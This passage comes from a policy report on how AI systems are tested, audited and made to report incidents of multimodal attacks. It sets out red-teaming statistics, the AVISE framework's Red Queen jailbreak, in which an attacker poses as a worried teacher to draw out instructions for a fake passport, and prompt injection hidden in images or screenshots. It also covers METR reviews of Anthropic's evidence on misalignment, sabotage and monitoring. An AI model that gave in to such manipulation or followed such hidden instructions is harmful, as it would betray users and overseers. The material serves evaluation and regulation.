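Attempts are rarely independent. Testers often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, and if one variant fails, the others from that template probably will too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 299 attempts are then equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends models that represent the clustering directly.

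Success rates also differ between scenarios. In the screen-control test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on average. If every scenario had that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, yet attackers never succeeded in about a fifth of the scenarios. The average therefore hides large differences between scenarios, and a real attacker would concentrate on the weakest ones. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested agent-hijacking attacks, similarly advises looking at results for each task and testing repeated attempts.

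Adaptive attackers cause a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from a standard benchmark. If 80 fixed attacks on GPT-5 Mini had all failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be just below 4%. Their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, with a median of 58 queries per success. The bound would be valid for the fixed attacks but would not predict what an adaptive attacker could do.

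An adaptive attacker is not necessarily an effective one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model that learned from up to ten turns did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn. Giving the attacking model better instructions helped more, raising its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%.

### Testing the testers

Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has carried out one trial, not 100. A single campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling unsafe systems from acceptable ones. This matters because 299 clean trials would, by Kaur's count, require 299 separate campaigns, which would probably be far too expensive.

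Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break the claims assistant, the odds that the assistant is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable systems and still 90% of unsafe ones, the same failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A team's high attack success rate on other systems therefore does not show that its clean reports are informative.

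The insurer could estimate the first of these rates with a positive control, a system with a known weakness. It might give the testers several copies of the assistant and disable the image filter in one without telling them which. If a team misses the weak copy, its clean reports are little evidence that a system is secure. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

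The cheapest adequate design probably uses fixed attacks across all 120 combinations and several independent adaptive campaigns against those that could cause the most harm. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate, so the insurer should treat the resulting odds as rough.

### Attacks with several steps

Some attacks work only if several steps succeed in a row. For example, an attacker might use a photograph to make the claims assistant save a false note, which later changes a payment decision. If a test finds no successful attack of this kind, how much that proves depends on what the attacker loses when a step fails.

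*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out the statistics for a related problem, an AI agent that might complete a dangerous task in stages. In its example, the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, an evaluator can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that claim for only ten attempts.

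The same reasoning applies to an outside attacker. If the claims assistant has a memory, testers need to check whether a false note remains in it after a failed attack. The calculation also assumes that success rates in real use are never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. This is hard to guarantee when the attacker is learning.

### Fixing, retesting and deciding when to test again

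After a successful attack, the developer repairs the system and tests it again. Repeating the old attack shows only that the repair stops that attack. The testers should also use variants that the developer has not seen, and then let adaptive attackers try to break the repaired system.

An adequate test must also check that the product still works with its defenses on. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to zero, from 91.5% for the agent that saw only screenshots and 87.0% for the browser agent. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%, respectively. Few users would keep such a detector switched on. The comparison also appears to use a fixed set of pages, so it does not show how the retrained detector would handle attackers who adapt to it.

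Nasr and colleagues found a similar drawback with PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without added defences, but only 39% with the filter.

The test plan should specify which changes will trigger a new test. These should include a different backup model, wider permissions and a change in how the software resizes images, as well as new models, tools and types of input. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier attacks whose instructions became visible only after the software had shrunk the image, so a change in resizing could expose a product to attacks that had previously failed.

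Not every change requires the whole test. If the insurer changes only how it resizes photographs, it can repeat just the 30 combinations that involve images, which takes 8,970 attempts at 299 per combination. Adding a sixth entry point creates 24 new combinations, which require 7,176 attempts. Raising the payment limit from €1,000 to €50,000 adds no combinations, but it makes a false payment far more serious and justifies new adaptive campaigns. Events outside the company should also prompt retesting, especially a newly published attack that works on similar products.

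### AVISE, an automated framework

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an open-source framework from the University of Oulu that automates much of this work. A test loads its settings, attacks the target, grades the answers and writes a report with full logs, statistics and suggested fixes. Users choose how many times to repeat each test, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

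They demonstrated the framework with 25 jailbreaks based on an earlier attack called Red Queen, in which the attacker pretends to suspect someone else of planning a crime and asks for help in preventing it. In one case, the attacker poses as a teacher worried that students are making a fake passport, and gradually moves the conversation towards instructions for making one. The attacker followed a fixed script in one version of the test, while in the other a small language model rewrote the later messages in response to the target's answers.

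The researchers ran both versions on nine open models and read the answers themselves. The fixed script produced harmful instructions in 19 of 225 conversations (8%), compared with 108 of 225 (48%) with rewriting. A modest amount of adaptation increased the success rate about sixfold.

The automatic grader scored the rewritten attacks as successful in 21 of 25 cases against Ministral 3 14B, three against Nemotron 3 Super and two against Qwen 3.5 35B. The 95% interval for the attack success rate against Qwen runs from 2% to 25%, so 25 cases are enough to distinguish a very weak model from a fairly strong one but not to rank the two strongest. The software's suggested minimum is 100 runs.

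The grader was right 92% of the time with rewriting and 79% with the fixed script. With the fixed script, it flagged 60 answers as harmful, but only 16 were. A company that relied on the grader would have greatly overestimated how well the fixed script worked, and so underestimated how much rewriting helped.

The published test covers only text models, though Lempinen and colleagues plan to extend the framework to multimodal systems. For now, a company could use its structure to test the claims assistant but would have to write its own image, sound and video attacks. Lempinen and colleagues also point out that the field has no standard criteria for deciding whether a system is secure enough, which makes it difficult to draft a law.

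### Should the law set a pass mark?

A law could set a maximum attack success rate, require companies to follow and document a sound method, or require them to argue that their system is safe enough for its purpose.

A **pass mark** is the easiest rule to understand and enforce. It lets customers compare products and stops a company from explaining away a serious weakness it has found. China's content test already has one. But the attack success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the system. With a 10% limit, Claude Fable 5.1 would have passed the coding test described earlier against one version of the attack software (9%) and failed it against the other (57%).

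Specifying the attacks in the law would bring back the weakness of fixed tests, and no single number of attempts would suit every harm. Kaur derives the strength of evidence needed from how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a test that finds no harm must reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 independent attempts to distinguish a 1% harm rate from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

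Pass marks make most sense where the attacks are physical objects that laboratories can standardise, as in some tests of biometric systems.

A **documented method** is more flexible. The law could require a company to report its entry points, its assumptions about attackers, the number of attempts, how it graded them and what it fixed. Kaur's reporting template covers much of this, and most of it uses information a laboratory already has. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers also record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did.

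A company could document an excellent test, find that half the attacks succeed and still release the product. Barrett and colleagues address this by asking developers to set limits on acceptable risk and use them when deciding whether to proceed. But their profile is voluntary and lets developers choose the limits.

A **safety argument**, often called a safety case, requires the company to explain why all its evidence, including evidence from outside the test, justifies using the system. This approach suits rare and severe harms, which no feasible number of test attacks can rule out. The insurer could argue, for example, that a hidden instruction cannot cause a large loss because separate software blocks payments above €1,000 and holds repeated payments to the same account. Those limits are better evidence than several thousand more failed attacks, provided someone has tested the software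 that enforces them.

Safety arguments are expensive to write and hard to judge. A regulator needs staff who can find a weak step in a long technical document, and a small company may have nobody who can write such an argument. Kaur also doubts that the statistical method would work for real safety arguments, which combine numbers with qualitative reasoning.

The strongest case is for requiring every provider the law covers to document its testing method, and to make a safety argument as well when a successful attack could cause severe harm. The law should also require providers to set their own limits before testing and to explain any release that exceeds them. A general pass mark would be premature while results depend so heavily on the choice of attacker.

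## Who would audit these systems, how often and with what access?

Few rules require outsiders to check the tests that AI companies run and document themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks for outside evaluators of the most capable models, with two exceptions. Six American companies promised outside audits in September 2026, but nobody can enforce the promise. India's guidelines set a minimum of one audit a year. Published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outsiders can find errors, although none of those reviews covered attacks through images or sound.

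### What an auditor can check

"Audit" can mean two things. In a process audit, the auditor reads documents and interviews staff to check whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. In a technical audit, the auditor tests the system itself.

At the insurer with the claims assistant, a process auditor might notice that the test plan omits the archive of old claims, or that nobody reads security alerts at weekends. But only a technical auditor, by planting a doctored photograph in the archive, would find out whether the assistant pays the claim. Most rules favour process audits, probably because they are cheaper and easier to standardise.

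Audits can be internal or independent. Internal auditors know the product and can usually see everything, but they work for the people who want to release it. Outsiders have less reason to go easy on the company, but with only an ordinary customer account they may be much weaker attackers than the company's own team. If a weak attacker finds no problems, that is little evidence that the system is secure, so access matters about as much as independence.

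### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on sale in the EU, its provider will have to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the AI Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and education, Article 43 lets the provider do this alone. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, then signs a declaration. A tool that scores candidates from recorded interviews could therefore reach the market without any outsider having tested whether altered video can distort its scores.

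An outside check is necessary in two main situations:

- **Biometric systems** whose provider has not fully applied the relevant listed standards.
- **Regulated products** whose own safety law requires an outside body. Most diagnostic software falls under such a rule in EU medical device law, so the hospital's X-ray program would get an outside check.

The claims assistant would probably not need a conformity assessment. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not the handling of damage claims.

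The outside examiner is a "notified body", a testing organisation that national authorities have approved. The provider chooses one and pays it. Annex VII of the Act sets out how notified bodies examine biometric systems. They start with the documents and, where relevant, get full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must run adequate tests themselves. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

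That order makes sense for protecting trade secrets, but it is poorly suited to testing for multimodal attacks. Optimising the strongest attack images requires access to the model's internals, which a notified body may not get. The body can still try readable instructions, printed patterns and attacks built on similar open models.

Under the Act, certificates last up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for products. While a certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and may run more tests. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment, but a newly published, better attack does not count as one. Neither route requires anyone to publish the test results.

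### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code provides for much more access. Appendix 3.5, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. These evaluators should get the same kind of access as the internal team. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activations and gradients, its chains of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The strongest known image attacks use gradients to compute an altered picture, so an evaluator with this access could run them.

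The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, but it does not settle who pays the evaluator. Signatories must give evaluators adequate resources, yet a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify as independent of that developer. The signatory chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the EU's AI Office.

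Under one of two exceptions, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if it cannot find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A signatory can also skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has already completed the full process, or one that was on the market before the Code's publication. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other change that would materially increase the risk.

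If a developer adds voice input to a model it has already assessed, the model's benchmark scores could stay the same while it becomes open to spoken jailbreaks. The exception should not apply if the developer can foresee that the change materially increases a systemic risk, but the developer makes that judgement first. The AI Office sees the justification in the developer's report on the model, normally by the time of release.

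Other parts of the Code are closer to a process audit. At least every 12 months, signatories assess whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they don't have to use an outside assessor. They must also assign someone to give the board assurance about risk management, with external assurance "as appropriate". This duty is in Measure 8.1. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies that measure as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying and offers a detailed checklist for it.

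The Code also provides for independent security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate. Those reviews cover theft of the model and unauthorised access to it, so a company could pass one and still sell an agent that obeys instructions in a screenshot.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

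1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

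The structure is sensible and most large banks would recognise it, but the important details are missing. The third layer, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has companies "partner with" an auditor. It sets no audit interval, no minimum access and no test of independence. The reports go to the company's own board.

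The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

It also fits multimodal security only loosely. The controls cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways, so they treat the model as a possible attacker. An auditor could include the separate problem of images that make a customer's assistant act against the customer, but does not have to.

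The US government also tests models itself. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). A voluntary framework for frontier models followed in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published this framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those tests include images or sound.

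### Audit clauses that California and New York dropped

A summer 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. The legislature removed this requirement before the governor signed the law in September 2025. Large developers must still publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a company that uses none has to disclose that.

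An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025.

The deleted clauses alone would have done little for multimodal security, because an auditor who checks a company against its own plan cannot object if the plan never mentions images. But the clauses would have created paid work for independent auditors and a legal basis on which later rules could require more specific tests.

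### India's yearly audits

India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, issued its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* in July 2025. They set a minimum of one audit a year, and sector regulators can ask for more. The audited organisation hires and pays an auditor from CERT-In's approved panel. The document is formally guidance, but CERT-In has statutory power to issue binding directions and can remove auditors from its panel.

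The guidelines say an audit can cover AI systems, along with source code, cloud services and red-team exercises. They apply to far more organisations than the Code or the accord, including companies that use AI but don't develop it. But the category is so broad that an Indian insurer with a similar claims assistant could agree with its auditor on a scope that covers the assistant's servers and access controls but leaves out tests with altered photographs.

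### What outside reviewers have established

The best evidence on outside review of frontier models comes from work on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models. METR has said it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations. Its access has varied a lot, so its reviews are useful for judging how much access matters.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

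The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that readers of the public report could not see.

Reviewers who only read documents can check whether an argument is coherent and whether the public version is fair, but they can't confirm that the underlying measurements are right because they don't repeat them.

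Careful reading can still catch factual mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get employee-like access. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says the team has six members, with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

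Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, accepted that catastrophic risk was low in July. But unlike Anthropic, METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of this concerned multimodal attacks. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. A customer cannot infer from METR's reviews whether Claude resists instructions hidden in a picture. The same review method would work for multimodal attacks, however. A reviewer with the logs of Anthropic's screen-control test could ask why the company did not use the stronger attack software that did so well in the coding test.

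### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Access | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, self-assessment | Provider | Nobody; there is no outside auditor | The provider's own | Before sale and after substantial modification | Authorities, if they ask |
| AI Act, notified body | Provider | Provider, from approved bodies | Documents and data first; the model as a last resort | Before sale, then periodic audits | Provider and authorities |
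| Code of Practice | Not settled | Signatory | Deep access to the model | At each full risk assessment, unless an exception applies | AI Office; evaluators control publication, within confidentiality limits |
| White House accord | Not specified | Company | Not specified | Not specified | Board committee |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from donations | Anthropic | Employee-like since October 2026 | No legal interval | The public, after redactions |
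| CERT-In guidelines | Audited organisation | Audited organisation, from an approved panel | Depends on the agreed scope | At least yearly | Audited organisation, with some data for CERT-In |

In every arrangement that uses an outside auditor, the audited organisation chooses the auditor. Only the notified bodies and the auditors on CERT-In's panel also answer to a public authority that can withdraw their approval, which gives them a reason not to be too lenient with the client.

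### Can the auditors be independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

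METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disputed whether a threshold had been crossed, which counts against the idea that it simply approves what it reviews. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. A reviewer who can lose access at any moment has a reason to avoid disputes that would lead to losing it, even if no one makes a threat.

Anthropic proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. The Code's definition is similar but also requires freedom from the company's control. Neither rule covers friendships or stops a company from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time. A law could go further by fixing the length of auditors' appointments and requiring a regulator's consent before a company dismisses its auditor.

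### Are there enough auditors?

There are probably too few qualified evaluators for the deeper kind of audit. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. With four specified risks each, a full round of outside evaluation would involve 20 to 60 assessments, most lasting at least the Code's suggested 20 business days. Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk, and few people combine knowledge of, say, chemical weapons with experience of attacking a model through sound.

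The Code's remedy for a shortage of auditors is to search for them early, and the AI Office can offer support to smaller signatories. Anthropic has spread the work across METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Panels of approved auditors like India's can expand supply faster, but auditors approved to audit networks may not be skilled at testing with adversarial images.

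A shortage of auditors is only part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that discussion of auditing is premature given the state of the science, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify. That seems right for loss of control, her subject, but multimodal security is easier to audit. An auditor can check a statement such as "No attack in this set made the assistant pay a false claim" if the company has recorded it with the test conditions.

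### Trade secrets and the auditor's own security

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since training details can help competitors and an image that successfully attacks a model can help criminals. The usual solution is to give the auditor full access but publish only a conclusion.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria. For the November reviews, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

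That right proved important in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public still got METR's main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence that METR could and could not discuss. This is a reasonable compromise for one review, but readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Regulators are better placed under the Code because the AI Office normally receives an unredacted copy of the company's report on a model.

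Deep access also makes auditors a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March 2026 and, in May, probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An auditor that held unreleased models or a library of working attack images would be a more attractive target. The Code requires evaluators to have information security protocols, and letting them work on the company's own hardware, as Anthropic does, avoids some of the need to copy sensitive material.

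Auditors can sometimes get broad access despite companies' secrecy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers with no contract find many flaws by experimenting. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who reports an image that jailbreaks a model may lose an account or receive a lawyer's letter. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers a jailbreak that breaches no computer's defences.

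The Code has the most detailed remedy. After release, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, under published selection criteria. Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically over the testing or the findings, which should rule out account bans. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, unlawfully access or use confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure. The signatory can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

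The promise appears to protect only evaluators to whom a company has given access. It also covers only models, so a researcher who sent an altered photograph to the insurer's assistant would have no protection from the insurer. A statutory safe harbour for anyone who tests in good faith and discloses responsibly would close both gaps, but it would need careful limits for live systems, because a test that makes the claims assistant pay real money looks much like fraud until the researcher reports it.

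### Yearly audits or audits after changes?

A yearly audit is predictable. Companies can budget for it, auditors can plan their staffing, and nobody has to argue about whether a change was big enough to require an audit. But these products can change a lot within a year. Claude Fable 5.1 did far better in the screen-control test than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released earlier the same year. A customer would have learned almost nothing about the later model from an audit of the earlier one, and the next change could just as easily make the results worse.

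Audits triggered by changes follow the product more closely. But the company usually decides what counts as a change, and it has a reason to describe a new encoder as routine maintenance. A narrow trigger, such as the AI Act's "substantial modification", also misses events outside the company.

Under the Code, the triggers for updating a signatory's report include material changes to the model, serious incidents or near misses with similar models, and better evaluation methods that undermine the earlier tests. A new technique for attacking the model through sound could therefore require an update even if the model had not changed. For their most capable models, signatories also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

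A similar combination would suit the insurer, with a yearly process audit and technical tests whenever one of the retest triggers in its test plan occurs. Because attackers improve, it should have at least one technical test a year even if no trigger occurs. The auditor could rerun a random sample of the insurer's own tests to check that the insurer recorded the results honestly, then spend most of its time on new adaptive attacks against payments and customer data.

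## Which attacks must be reported, to whom and how fast?

Whether a company has to report an attack depends on the harm, the company's role and, under some laws, the size of the AI model. No major reporting law treats an attack differently because it came through a picture or a recording. If an assistant leaks customer records after processing a doctored photograph, data protection and product security laws usually require the first reports within one to three days. The laws written for AI mostly concern much more serious harm, and the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems has not started in practice.

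### What counts as a serious incident?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

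Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products) in the country where it happened. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a system would count as causing a harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. The link can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, software misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

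The same reasoning would cover a scan altered by an attacker, but none of the draft's examples involves an attack. The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use" of the system. A provider would have a weak case for putting an attack in that category, because Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the threats a provider may have to address.

The draft sets high thresholds for reporting. To be reportable, a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, for example because it destroys equipment that is hard to replace or records that nobody can restore. If a faked camera image shut down a water plant for a day and the plant then restarted undamaged, the provider would probably not have to report it. Infringements of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". That would include a face recognition system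 often misidentifying people of certain ethnic backgrounds, but not a single burglar getting past the system with printed glasses.

To be reportable, property damage must impair the property's intended use and should exceed 5% of its purchase price. This test fits physical damage, such as a wrecked machine, better than money lost to fraud.

Other laws take some of the most obvious multimodal cases out of Article 73. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so a provider whose software missed a tumour in an altered scan would report the patient's injury under medical device law instead. Article 73 does not apply to cars at all, so it would not cover a crash caused by a sticker on a road sign. The draft still lists machinery, such as factory robots, among the products Article 73 covers, but the 2026 amendment changed that.

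### Deadlines under Article 73

The provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is also a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that does not yet know enough can file an incomplete first report. Once a report is filed, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

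Deployers have a shorter deadline. They must tell the provider "immediately", which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours, and then tell the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A company that bought a recruitment tool could therefore have to file the report itself.

The European Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). In May 2026 the Commission's website still presented it as a draft. Parts of it are plainly unfinished. For example, a sentence on when a provider should contact its notified body breaks off after a colon. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

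The August 2026 start date on the consultation page is out of date. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice nobody has to report anything under it until the postponed rules for those systems take effect, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

### Deadlines for the most capable models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a duty to report. Article 55 requires them to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. It gives no number of days. The Code of Practice does, for companies that have signed it:

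| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs that contributed to the incident and any safeguards that failed. A complete report should therefore include any altered picture or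 recording that contributed, even though no deadline depends on it.

The second row of the table matters most for security, and it has no counterpart in the Act's definition. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), separate Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that a break-in with no lasting damage is not a serious incident.

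The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report doubtful cases, although a report can still lead to an investigation.

### Security and privacy laws that apply to AI products

Three EU laws that say little or nothing about AI have much shorter deadlines.

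**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers software as well as devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send a first warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They then have a month to file a final report on a severe incident. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The manufacturer files once, through a platform that passes the report to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

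A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so a researcher's demonstration does not start the 24-hour reporting deadline. Susceptibility to prompt injection fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability reasonably well, because it is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A manufacturer could argue that every language model is susceptible to hidden instructions and that this is a limit of the technology rather than a flaw in its product, but that argument is weak if the product gave the model access to customer records it did not need.

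It is doubtful that prompt injection can be fixed, but under the Act the 14-day period for the final report can start with a mitigating measure as well as a corrective one. Withdrawing the assistant's access to the records should therefore be enough to start it.

The **NIS2** directive sets security rules for essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care and cloud computing. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after the notification. Reporting under NIS2 can also reduce what must be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act. For AI in critical infrastructure, the European Commission would require only infringements of fundamental rights to be reported under the AI Act. Banks and insurers report major IT incidents under a separate law, the Digital Operational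 Resilience Act. The first report is due within four hours of the company classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the company becomes aware of the incident.

**The GDPR**, the EU's data protection law, applies to any breach of personal data. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A supplier that processes the data on the controller's behalf must tell the controller without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour limit to 96 hours and requiring controllers to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

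### The United States, China and India

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken into other systems. Most of the relevant rules therefore come from the states. California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, set a limit of 72 hours.

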